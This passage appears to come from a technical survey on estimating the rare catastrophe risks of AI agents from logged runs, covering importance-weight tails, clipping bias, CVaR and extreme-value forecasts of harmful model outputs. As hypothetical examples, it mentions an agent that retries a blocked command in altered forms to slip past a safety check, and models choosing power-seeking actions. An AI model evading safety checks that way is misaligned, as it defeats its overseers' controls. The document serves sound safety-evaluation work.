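All these limits require overlap. Suppose the new agent also uses a migration command in one run out of 1,000, and the old agent never used it. If the command is harmless, the new agent's catastrophe probability is still 1 in 10,000. If it always wipes a table, the probability is 11 in 10,000. Both possibilities fit the log equally well, however long it is.

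Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, separate the two parts explicitly:

value of π = part from logged actions + part from never-logged actions.

Reweighting can estimate the part of the catastrophe probability that comes from logged actions. The part that comes from never-logged actions lies between 0 and q, where q is the probability that the target policy takes such an action. This gives an interval of width q for the total. The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind for missing outcomes, and reporting such an interval instead of a single number is called *partial identification*. The pessimistic estimator described earlier, which counts every unsupported case as the worst possible outcome, gives the upper end of the interval.

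Without further assumptions, the evaluator can show that the new agent's catastrophe probability is below 1 in 10,000 only if q is also below 1 in 10,000. In longer runs, q is the chance that a run contains at least one never-logged action, because everything after that action is also unknown. If each step has a 0.1 percent chance of a never-logged action, q is 9.5 percent after 100 steps.

The average weight in the log estimates 1 − q, but it is too noisy to reveal a small q. In the example, the average should be 0.999, with a standard error of about 0.003. A better method is to go through the logged situations and add up the target policy's probabilities for actions the behavior policy could not have taken.

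The gap is largest when the old agent always takes the same action in the same situation. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) warns that weighting such a log can't identify the effects of any other action. If the new agent nearly always makes at least one different choice during a run, q is close to 1 and the interval covers almost every possible value. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats actions that appear nowhere in the log as harder still.

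### Assumptions that narrow the interval

Khan and colleagues mainly study the assumption that an action's average outcome changes gradually between situations. Suppose the old agent issued the risky command only on tables of up to 100 gigabytes, and the command failed 0.1 percent of the time on 100-gigabyte tables. The new agent would issue it on a 150-gigabyte table in one run out of 1,000. If the failure rate can change by at most 0.01 percentage points per gigabyte, it is at most 0.6 percent at 150 gigabytes. These runs add at most 6 in a million to the catastrophe probability, compared with at most 1,000 in a million without the assumption.

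The result depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of change. Khan and colleagues tested several rates on a yeast dataset, using a behavior policy that dropped every action with a probability below 5 percent. With a rate of 2, their intervals contained the true answer in 86 percent of trials with 5,000 observations, but in less than 10 percent of trials with 10,000, because outcomes in the larger logs usually varied faster than the assumed rate, which left the interval undefined. With a rate of 4, coverage reached 98 percent, close to the 99 percent for intervals that assumed no smoothness.

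More data exposed the mistake in this test because outcomes varied too fast within the logged situations. A sudden change outside those situations would not show up in the log. Such a change is quite plausible for dangerous actions, since the old agent's designers may have set the 100-gigabyte limit because they knew larger tables cause trouble.

The smoothness assumption also relates outcomes of the same action across different situations, so it can't help with the migration command, which has no logged uses. In the worst case, halving the error of the estimates takes roughly 1,000 times as much data when eight features describe each situation, as in the yeast data.

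Khan and colleagues also consider monotonicity, the assumption that outcomes move in one direction as some score rises. When a cautious policy produced the log, this assumption usually gives a lower limit on risk, although an upper limit would be more useful. For example, if risk increases with the size of the table, the failures on small tables give a lower limit for the risk on large ones, but no upper limit.

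Another option is to modify the policy being evaluated so that it takes only actions the log covers. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this no longer evaluates the original policy. It can still be useful if the company changes the agent in the same way, for example by blocking the migration command. The interval then disappears because the agent can't take the unknown action, but the evaluator has to know what the agent would do instead.

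### Near misses as stand-ins

Logs often contain many near misses. Suppose 1 in 20 uses of the risky command targets a live table, and a safety check stops all but 2 percent of these attempts. The log then contains about 50 of these attempts, including any that got through. The evaluator can estimate how often the new agent would make one (0.5 percent of runs) with a relative error of about 14 percent.

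To get from there to the catastrophe probability, the evaluator has to multiply by the chance that an attempt succeeds:

catastrophe probability = probability of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds.

If the chance that an attempt succeeds must also be estimated from the log, using the near misses does not make the estimate of the catastrophe probability more precise. Fifty attempts contain one catastrophe on average, so the relative error is again about 100 percent. If none of the 50 succeeded, the upper limit on the chance of success is 3/50, or 6 percent, and the upper limit on the catastrophe probability is 0.005 × 0.06, or 3 in 10,000, the same as without the near misses.

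Near misses become valuable when the second factor can be estimated from data outside the logs. Engineers could test the safety check 5,000 times on copies of the tables. If it failed about 100 times, they would know its failure rate with a relative error of about 10 percent. Combining this with the 50 logged attempts would give the catastrophe probability with a relative error of about 17 percent, even if the logs contained no catastrophes.

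This works only if the failure rate from the tests also applies to the new agent. An agent that retries a blocked command in slightly different forms may get past the check in 10 percent of its attempts instead of 2 percent. If it makes attempts in only 0.2 percent of runs, it has fewer than half as many near misses as an agent with the original figures, but twice the catastrophe probability. The product also leaves out catastrophes without a recorded attempt, such as a wipe through a tool that the safety check doesn't cover.

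The count of near misses has to come from the complete log, because voluntary incident reports don't show how many attempts went unreported. Drug safety guidance likewise advises against calculating frequencies from spontaneous reports.

When nobody has labeled near misses, a learned score can substitute for the labels. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) uses such a score to estimate how often a policy takes a "catastrophic" action, defined as one that leaves no chance of completing the task. This definition would exclude many real disasters, since an agent can erase a database table and still complete its task.

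In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a model on the outcomes of earlier robot runs to predict which situations will lead to failure. They describe its scores as a ranking rather than calibrated probabilities, partly because they rebalance the training data to make failures less rare. If failures make up 1 in 1,000 real cases but half of the training examples, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real risk of about 0.1 percent. An evaluator who knows the exact rebalancing can convert an otherwise accurate score to a real probability. But He and colleagues also change some labels, for instance by marking the last few steps before a robot's fall as failures, and no simple conversion can correct for that.

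## Importance weights that grow heavy-tailed over long runs

A run's importance weight is the product of the ratios at its steps, so small differences between two policies compound. If the target policy is 10 percent more likely than the behavior policy to take each of a run's 100 actions, the run's weight is 1.1 to the power of 100, or about 13,800. If no run can have a larger weight, the 3W/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.41 on the target policy's catastrophe probability after 100,000 logged runs without a catastrophe. If the two policies were identical, the limit would be 0.00003.

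### How the weights spread

The weights always average 1 over runs of the behavior policy, but the average of their squares, E(w²), can grow quickly. The logarithm of a weight is a sum with one term per step, and sums of many terms tend toward a normal distribution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the weight is therefore roughly log-normal and that its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run, which researchers call the *curse of horizon*.

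Suppose the log-ratios at different steps are independent and normal with variance s². Their mean must be −s²/2 for the weights to average 1, and over H steps

E(w²) = exp(H × s²).

With s = 0.3, the two policies' probabilities for an action typically differ by a factor of up to about 1.35. Over 100 steps, E(w²) is exp(9), or about 8,100. The *effective sample size*, roughly n/E(w²), is the number of runs of the target policy that would be about as informative as the weighted log. A log of 100,000 runs therefore has an effective sample size of about 12. Half of the target policy's runs have a weight above 90, but only one in 740 of the behavior policy's runs does.

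For a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) is a step. The table gives the largest s at which a log's effective size is still 1 percent of its nominal size.

| Tokens per run | Largest s per token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.021 |
| 100,000 | 0.0068 |

In a run of 100,000 tokens, the two models' probabilities could typically differ by less than 1 percent per token. Actual differences are uneven because many tokens are nearly forced and a few are real choices, but only the total variance matters. A new model that issues the same commands as the old one but words its reasoning differently would have enormous weights for reasons irrelevant to safety.

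*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) reduces this waste by dropping from the product any steps in states that don't affect the return. If only ten of the 100 steps matter, E(w²) falls from 8,100 to about 2.5, and the log is worth about 41,000 runs. However, the evaluator has to know which steps are irrelevant, and this is hard to establish for a rare catastrophe because the log contains few examples of it.

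### Warning signs that are missing from the log

Evaluators usually estimate the effective sample size from the weights they have:

effective sample size ≈ (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The earlier log of five runs, with weights 2, 0.5, 0, 1.5 and 1, has an effective sample size of 25/7.5, or about 3.3. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes the link between effective sample size and E(w²), which equals one plus the χ² divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

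The formula can greatly overstate the effective sample size when the weights are heavy-tailed, which is when it is most needed. In the 100-step example, half of E(w²) comes from runs with weights above 730,000, which the behavior policy produces about once in a billion runs. A log of 100,000 runs will almost certainly contain none, so the formula will typically give an effective sample size of around 150 instead of 12. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a simulation in which the estimated variance of the weights was lower for runs of 64 steps than for runs of 32, even with 100,000 episodes. The true variance can't fall as steps are added, but the simulation missed the rare episodes with the largest weights in the longer runs.

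Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give an example that translates easily into policies. At each of 100 steps, the behavior policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the target policy chooses the first with probability 0.7. They estimated the average weight, which is known to be 1, from up to a million draws. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout, but the true standard error is 1.7 even at a million draws, because E(w²) is about 2.8 million. They also prove that a test based on the estimated variance will probably be passed by some sample size that doesn't depend on the policies. The sample size in the proof is impractically large, but the example shows that the problem arises in ordinary samples too.

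E(w²) is itself a pessimistic guide to how much data is enough, because extremely rare logs with enormous weights contribute so much to it. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that an estimate is usually accurate once the number of runs is well above

exp(average of log w over runs of the target policy),

provided that log w doesn't vary too much. In the example with normal log-ratios, this is exp(4.5), or about 90, but log w varies enough to make the requirement uncertain by a factor of 20 or more. For a catastrophe with probability p, the average covers only the target policy's catastrophic runs, and the evaluator must divide the result by p. If those runs have weights of around 90 and p is 1 in 10,000, the requirement is on the order of 900,000 runs.

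With much less data than this, the estimate is usually too low. Suppose both policies cause catastrophes equally often, catastrophes are unrelated to the weights, and the log contains ten catastrophes. If all ten had the same weight, the relative error would be about 32 percent. With weights as spread out as in the 100-step example, the typical estimate is about an eighth of the true probability, and the estimate is too low in nearly nine logs out of ten. The remaining logs contain a catastrophe with a very large weight, so their estimates are far too high.

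### Measuring the shape of the tail

A better diagnostic looks at how quickly the largest weights thin out. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails, to the largest weights in the sample (about 950 of them in a log of 100,000). The shape parameter k is larger for heavier tails. The weights have a finite variance if k is below 0.5 and a finite mean if it is below 1. As a rule of thumb, they put the number of runs needed for a usable estimate at

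10^(1/(1 − k)).

The number of runs needed for a reliable estimate grows rapidly with k, the shape parameter of a Pareto distribution fitted to the largest importance weights. It is 100 at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and 10 billion at 0.9. At k = 0.7, halving the error takes ten times as much data. "Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling" recommends distrusting any estimate with a fitted k above 0.7, or above a lower threshold for samples of fewer than 2,000.

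The fitted k can reveal an unreliable estimate even when the weights have an upper limit and therefore a finite variance, as they normally do in a run of limited length. Vehtari and colleagues tested this with bounded weights, drawing 10,000 samples from a distribution that differed slightly from the target in each of up to 1,024 dimensions. Adding dimensions works like adding steps. By 128 dimensions, only a few samples had a weight that mattered, and the fitted k rose past 0.7, correctly signaling the failure. It rose because the largest weights in the sample were so far below the limit that they behaved as if there were none. In the 100-step example, the fitted k for 100,000 runs would be about 0.9, a much clearer warning than an effective sample size of 150.

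The fit still can't detect a danger that doesn't appear in the sample. An example that Chatterjee and Diaconis devised against their own preferred diagnostic, the largest weight's share of the total, shows why. Suppose half of the target policy's runs use a command that the behavior policy uses in one run out of a million, and the policies otherwise behave alike. In a log without the command, every run has a weight of 0.5, so the effective sample size equals the number of runs and there is no tail to fit. The average weight would reveal the problem, because it would be 0.5 instead of 1. But if the target policy used the command in only 1 percent of its runs, the average would be 0.99, and most evaluators would see nothing wrong.

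A good value of k for the whole log is also only weak evidence that an estimated catastrophe probability is reliable, because that estimate depends only on the weights of the catastrophic runs. Vehtari and colleagues recommend also fitting the tail of the weighted outcomes when it may differ from the tail of the weights. Ten logged catastrophes provide too few weights for a meaningful fit.

### What clipping does to a catastrophe estimate

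The simplest remedy for huge weights is to *clip* them, replacing every weight above a limit M with M. This reduces the variance, but it can only lower the expected estimate of a catastrophe probability. With C = 1 for catastrophic runs and 0 for others, the proof takes one line:

min(w, M) × C ≤ w × C for every run, so E(min(w, M) × C) ≤ E(w × C) = p.

Clipping the weights at M lowers the expected estimate of the catastrophe probability by E((w − M)₊ × C), the excess weight of the catastrophic runs. If all of these runs have weight 13,800 and M is 316, the expected estimate is 44 times too low. Clipping also makes CVaR look better on average, because it shrinks the estimated shortfall at every cutoff. Underestimating the mean of a positive score is cautious, but underestimating a probability of harm makes a policy look safer than it is.

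Pareto smoothing, as Vehtari and colleagues call it, replaces the largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted tail instead of a single limit. In their experiments it was nearly always more accurate than clipping at about √n. But no smoothed weight can exceed the largest weight in the sample, so smoothing can't make up for missing runs. When k is above 0.7, the bias becomes larger than the random error, and the usual standard error no longer describes the accuracy.

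Self-normalization can't make up for runs missing from the log either. In the example of 100 choices between two actions, 88 percent of the target policy's runs contain the first action at least 65 times, but only 0.18 percent of the behavior policy's runs do. A log of 100 runs has an 84 percent chance of containing no such run, in which case the estimated probability of such a run is zero. An average raw weight far from 1 might have warned of the problem, but self-normalization removes this one warning sign by forcing the average to be 1.

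### The log-sum-exponential estimator

A newer estimator limits the influence of large terms gradually. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, study single decisions with non-negative rewards r and propose

estimate = (1/λ) × log( (1/n) × Σ exp(λ wᵢ rᵢ) ), with λ < 0.

When a weighted reward is very large, its exponential term is almost zero, so increasing the weighted reward further barely changes the sum. As λ approaches zero, the formula approaches the plain weighted average.

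Their guarantee holds even when the weighted rewards have infinite variance. It requires only that the average of (w × r)^(1 + ε) be finite for some ε between 0 and 1. With λ = −n^(−1/(1 + ε)), the error bound shrinks as n^(−ε/(1 + ε)). For ε = 1, this is the usual 1/√n. Halving the bound takes eight times as much data for ε = 0.5 and about 2,000 times as much for ε = 0.1.

In one simulation with rewards that grew extremely fast in the tail, the new estimator had a mean squared error of 0.67 over 10,000 logs of 1,000 decisions each. The error was about 134 for both clipping and self-normalization, because these methods limit only the weights, while much of the error in this test came from the rewards. However, the new estimator's estimates were too low by 0.6 on average, compared with a true value of about 5.9.

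The direction of this error is no accident. The estimate rises with λ and reaches the plain average only at zero, so for negative λ it is never above the plain average. When r is a flag for a rare catastrophe, the estimate is approximately

(1/n) × Σ Cᵢ × (1 − exp(−|λ| wᵢ)) / |λ|.

Each catastrophic run therefore counts for at most 1/|λ|, so the method works as a soft form of clipping. With ε = 1, that limit is √n, which a common rule for ordinary clipping also uses.

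Suppose a log of 100,000 runs contains one catastrophe with weight 13,800, and the other weights add up to 100,000.

| Method | Estimated catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| Plain weighted average | 0.138 |
| Self-normalized | 0.121 |
| Clipped at √n, or 316 | 0.0032 |
| Log-sum-exponential, λ = −1/√n | 0.0032 |

The plain estimate is extremely noisy, since one more or one fewer catastrophe would change it by 0.138. The estimates in the last two rows are steadier because they give almost no weight to the only catastrophe in the log. Behnamnia and colleagues present being insensitive to abnormally large values as a way to protect against noisy rewards. That is reasonable for clicks and ratings, but in a log of dangerous actions, the abnormally large value may be the only accurate piece of evidence.

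An evaluator can reverse the direction of the error by clipping the weights of the *harmless* runs and subtracting their weighted average from 1. The result is on average at least p, because any weight lost to clipping counts as catastrophic. On average, the two clipped estimates bracket the true probability, and the expected gap between them is 1 − E(min(w, M)), whatever the catastrophe is. In the 100-step example with normal log-ratios and M = 316, the gap is 0.24, which is far too wide to certify a probability of 1 in 10,000, but it measures how much of the target policy's behavior the clipped estimate leaves out.

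### What the Markov property can save

None of these remedies adds information to the log, and without further assumptions the exponential growth may be unavoidable. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) notes that the best achievable error guarantees then grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a safeguard fails only after one particular sequence of 20 two-way choices. A behavior policy that chooses at random follows that sequence about once in a million runs. A target policy might follow it every time, but a log of 100,000 runs from the behavior policy would usually contain no example of the failure.

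The Markov property helps when many different sequences of actions lead to the same situations. The evaluator can then ask how often each policy reaches a situation, however it got there. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, describe the resulting *marginal* weight,

ω(s, a) = how often π takes action a in situation s / how often β does,

where both frequencies are shares of all steps, with later steps discounted. Multiplying each logged score by its marginal weight and adding up the scores of a run gives an estimate of the mean return. Their bound on the squared error is proportional to the average of ω² over the logged steps.

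On the file server, where archiving and deleting are the only actions and the situation never changes, the marginal weights ω are 0.5 and 3 for runs of any length, and the average of ω² is 2. For the whole-run weights w over twenty decisions, E(w²) is 2²⁰, or about a million.

This works for the mean because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. A probability such as F(t) depends on the whole return at once, so the scores can't be weighted separately. The solution is to add the return so far to the description of the situation. At the end of the run, the extended situation contains the full return, and

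F(t) = average over runs of β of ω(G) × 1{G ≤ t},

where ω(g) is the probability of return g under π divided by its probability under β. This weight is the average of w over all of β's runs with the same return. Averaging removes variation, so ω is never more spread out than w.

To find ω without multiplying ratios over whole runs, the evaluator works forward from the first step. At each step, it multiplies the estimated probability that π is in each extended situation by π's action probabilities and the logged frequencies of what followed, which gives the probabilities for the next step. Dividing these probabilities by β's frequencies gives the marginal weights. The same weights apply to the shortfall in the CVaR formula, because it is also a function of the final return.

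A catastrophe probability needs a much smaller extension, a flag for whether the catastrophe has already happened. If the step where it first happens scores 1 and all other steps score 0, the catastrophe probability is a mean return, which existing marginal methods can estimate. In 1,000 runs of twenty decisions on the file server, about 39 contain a disaster. The marginal weights at the steps where these disasters happen are slightly below 3, because the new agent is a little less likely to have avoided disaster until then. With known marginal weights, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, close to the direct method's 1.7 and far below the 1,300 for whole-run weights. Both the marginal and direct methods gain precision by pooling steps that they treat as equivalent.

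Both methods are therefore wrong in the same cases. If deletions become dangerous only from the ninth one on, as in the earlier example, the description of the situation must include a count of earlier deletions, and the marginal weights of the dangerous steps are then around 100 or more. In the example with the sequence of 20 choices, even a perfect description of the situation leaves a marginal weight of about a million at the last step. The weak-overlap analysis accordingly allows marginal ratios with heavy tails. Its estimator for the mean keeps the usual guarantees if the squared ratios have a finite average, but in harder cases the best possible convergence rate is slower than usual.

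For a language-model agent, the full state is the whole transcript so far. Hardly any two runs share a transcript, so runs can't be pooled, and the marginal weight equals the weight of the run. The evaluator has to replace the transcript with a summary, such as the state of the files and the permissions granted. Any reduction in the data needed then depends on the assumption that nothing left out of the summary affects what happens next.

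### Marginal weights for whole distributions

In 2022, Huang and colleagues listed the extension of marginal weights from the mean to return distributions and risk figures as a question for future work. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) comes close to an answer. It trains a function f to predict a run's weight from its starting situation and total return, by minimizing the average of

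(w − f(start, G))².

The best possible f is the average weight of all runs with that start and return, which is exactly the marginal weight needed to estimate a distribution. But f is still trained on products of ratios over whole runs. When the policies differ and runs are long, nearly all of these products are close to zero and a few are enormous, so estimating f still suffers from the curse of horizon. The paper warns that most function approximators will learn to output zero.

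Other work since then avoids run weights. *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (2023) criticizes earlier estimators of return distributions because their variance grows exponentially with the horizon. It instead extends fitted evaluation, which learns from single steps, to whole distributions. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* uses the same approach. Both methods avoid the variance of multiplying importance weights over many steps, but they introduce error from the fitted model.

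## Losses with no known ceiling and extrapolation past the worst logged outcome

Even when every importance weight is 1, an evaluator may be unable to put an upper bound on CVaR, because the losses can have a heavy tail or no known maximum. For example, an agent that rents cloud servers usually wastes up to $100 on a bad run, but it could run up a $1 million bill by leaving a cluster running.

### Why a guarantee needs a worst case

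Suppose the evaluator has 3,000 runs of the agent itself, and none of them lost more than $100. By the 3/n rule, larger losses could still have a probability of 0.001. In the worst distribution that fits this limit, all of the 0.001 lies at the largest possible loss. The upper limit on the average loss in the worst 1 percent of runs is then

(0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.009 × 100) / 0.01 = $100,090.

The limit would still be $100,000 if every logged loss were zero, because it depends almost entirely on the length of the log and the assumed maximum loss. Doubling that maximum doubles the limit. Lowering the limit to $1,100 would take 300,000 runs without a loss above $100, or 3 million if a run's weight can be as high as 10.

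The confidence band in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* needs an assumed smallest return, which sets the maximum loss. The limit on CVaR is an area under the edge of the band divided by α, a construction from *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019). In that paper's experiments, the limit was usually much tighter than Brown's earlier bound, but any construction needs an assumed maximum loss. Adding a 1 in 100,000 chance of a loss M to any distribution raises CVaR at the 1 percent level by about M/1,000, and M can be arbitrarily large. But a log of 3,000 runs contains no such loss 97 percent of the time, and the evaluator then reports the same limit as before the addition. So without an assumed maximum, no finite limit can hold with 95 percent confidence for every distribution.

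Value at risk doesn't have this problem, as *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) notes. In the example, at most 0.1 percent of runs lose more than $100, so the value at risk for the worst 1 percent is at most $100, however large the rare bills are.

An evaluator can also set a ceiling by counting every loss above $10,000 as $10,000. The limit on CVaR then falls to $1,090, which is valid for the capped loss. This is reasonable if losses above the cap make no further difference, for example because a $10,000 loss would already bankrupt the company. Otherwise the cap leaves out the part of the tail that the evaluator was worried about.

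### Power-law losses

Without a ceiling, the evaluator has to assume something about how quickly large losses become rare. A common assumption for heavy tails is a *power law*: beyond some point, the chance of a loss above x is proportional to x^(−a). If v is the value at risk, expressed as a loss, the fraction (v/x)^a of the tail's losses exceeds x. Adding up these fractions from v upward gives the average excess over v, which is v/(a − 1), so

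CVaR = v + v/(a − 1) = v × a/(a − 1).

The sum is infinite when a is 1 or less. The last column of the table gives the share of CVaR that comes from the worst 1% of losses in the tail.

| Exponent a | CVaR / value at risk | Share from the worst hundredth of the tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% |
| 1 or less | infinite | – |

A log of 10,000 runs has 100 losses in its worst 1 percent. If the tail exponent is 1.1, two thirds of the CVaR for that 1 percent comes from losses so rare that the log contains one of them on average. The average of finitely many logged losses is always finite, so computing it can never reveal that the true CVaR is infinite.

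The exponent is also hard to estimate. With 100 tail losses and a true exponent of 1.5, a 95 percent interval typically runs from about 1.25 to 1.9. CVaR could then be anywhere from 2.1 to 5 times the value at risk.

*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives guarantees for unbounded losses with light tails. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* covers heavier tails if the average of L^p is finite for some p between 1 and 2. The error shrinks as n^(−(p − 1)/p). For a power law with exponent a, p must be below a, so when a is 1.1, halving the error takes more than 2,000 times as much data. The bound also contains a constant that depends on the unknown distribution, so an evaluator can't calculate its value in dollars.

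An infinite CVaR means that the estimate depends on the ceiling on losses, since nobody can lose more money than exists. With an exponent of 1 and a value at risk of $100, capping losses at $1 million gives a CVaR of about $1,000, and capping them at $1 billion gives about $1,700. The $1,000 estimate is a hundred times smaller than the $100,000 limit that applies without the power-law assumption, and the log can't confirm that assumption for losses larger than any it contains.

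### The generalized Pareto formula

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. It offers a more general shape for the tail than a power law. Choose a high threshold u, and let ζ be the fraction of losses above it. For a very wide class of distributions, the chance of exceeding u by more than y is approximately

ζ × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. The part after ζ is the generalized Pareto distribution, the same model that Pareto smoothing fits to the largest importance weights. At ξ = 0 it becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A positive ξ gives a power law with exponent 1/ξ, and a negative ξ gives a hard ceiling at u + σ/|ξ|.

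The approximation becomes exact only as u approaches the largest possible loss, by a theorem from the 1970s that *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) uses to estimate CVaR during training. For a level α smaller than ζ, the fitted formula gives, with both figures as losses,

value at risk = u + (σ/ξ) × ((ζ/α)^ξ − 1)

CVaR = value at risk + (σ + ξ × (value at risk − u)) / (1 − ξ).

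The second formula requires ξ to be below 1, the condition that *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) gives for a finite tail average. The method is attractive because the same fitted ξ and σ apply to every α. An evaluator can fit these two numbers to a hundred moderately bad losses, then calculate the loss to expect once in a million runs.

Far past the data, however, the result depends strongly on ξ. The next table uses σ = 1 and a threshold that 1 percent of losses exceed.

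| Shape ξ | Chance of exceeding the threshold by 20 | CVaR, worst 1%, above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 2 in 100 billion | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 in 10 million | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 in a million | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 1.43 |

As the shape ξ rises from 0 to 0.3, the probability of the disaster grows by a factor of about 740,000, while CVaR at the 1 percent level rises by less than half a unit. A log of 10,000 runs has 100 losses above the threshold, so the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√100. If the true shape is 0.1, a typical 95 percent interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.32, which covers every shape in the table. The same log is therefore compatible with the disaster being impossible and with it happening more than once in 100,000 runs. Even if the evaluator knew σ exactly, a million runs would narrow the range only to between about 6 in 100 million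 and 4 in 10 million.

Lowering the threshold gives more losses to fit, but they may no longer follow the formula. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A common approach is to plot the estimates for many thresholds and choose a threshold from the first range where the estimates are stable.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

The formula applies only to losses that vary in size, but many catastrophes either happen or don't, such as a model giving instructions for making a nerve agent. For these cases, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how close each query comes to causing the behavior. It uses the query's *elicitation probability*, p, which is the chance that one answer to the query shows the behavior. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a p of one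 in a million. If millions of people use the model, the risk comes mostly from the queries with the highest p, and a small test set probably contains none of them.

Their method extrapolates from the riskiest queries in the test set:

1. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p and has no upper limit.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the fraction S of queries that score higher.
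3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score found there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The printed formula for the last step has the wrong sign for b; the score should be −(log n + b)/a. Extreme value theory predicts a straight line in step 3 when the largest scores follow a *Gumbel distribution*. This corresponds to ξ = 0 in the formula above, applied to scores instead of losses.

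Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10^−4. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The forecast p is about 0.002 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 0.017 for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers computed the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or one of their two base models would answer each query with a particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, which assumes that −log p is log-normal.

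| Result | Gumbel fit to the top ten | Log-normal fit to all |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts below the true value | 34% | 72% |

The second row matters more for safety. The log-normal baseline illustrates the error that can result when ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced its error by only 0.08 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.68 for the Gumbel fit.

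A mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a decision about whether to release a model. Accuracy also varied widely between forecasts. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, but if the mean error covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

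The forecasts were better in some other tests. When the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term, the mean error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. That test was easier, though, because they sampled at most 500 answers per query and so could not measure probabilities below 1 in 500. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that adapt a model to a job) and forecast how many would make a model choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The Gumbel fit was off by 1.05 orders of magnitude in that test, and the log-normal fit by 4.10.

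All of these forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between the two, and they point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Off-policy evaluation violates the same-distribution assumption by design, because a new model has its own elicitation probability for every query, and a new agent's earlier actions also change the situations it faces later.

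If users of a new system phrase requests a little differently from users in the log, the ten highest scores could be completely different. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful queries 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million for one query about spreading xenophobia and 28 percent for its riskiest rewording.

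Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case on unseen queries, using per-query probabilities estimated by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If a fraction F of test queries has a probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability above t is 1 − Fⁿ. The forecasts agreed well with the outcomes. But the researchers had split the 7,725 rewordings at random, with 30 percent in the test set and 70 percent in the unseen set, so the unseen set was little more than twice as large and nearly every query had rewordings in both.

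### Extrapolating from a weighted log

Importance weights can correct for a known shift before the evaluator extrapolates. Statisticians have developed this for medical and economic data, where the two policies are "treat everyone" and "treat no one". Deuber, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, start from the loss q that the target policy exceeds with a moderately small probability τ, such as 1 percent, which they estimate from the weighted log. They then estimate the tail's shape with a weighted version of the classical Hill estimator:

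γ = (1/(nτ)) × Σ wᵢ × log(Lᵢ/q), adding up only the runs with a loss Lᵢ above q.

For a power law, γ estimates 1/a. The loss that the target policy exceeds with a much smaller probability p is then approximately

q × (τ/p)^γ.

This example has far too few losses for real use. In a log of 1,000 runs, q is $50 at τ = 1 percent, and three runs exceed it, with losses of $55, $100 and $400 and weights of 4, 4 and 2. The formula gives γ = 0.73 and puts the loss that the new agent exceeds once in 100,000 runs at about $7,800. Without the weights, γ would be 0.96 and that loss would be about $37,000. The old agent's log makes the new agent's tail look heavier than it is, because the largest loss has the smallest weight.

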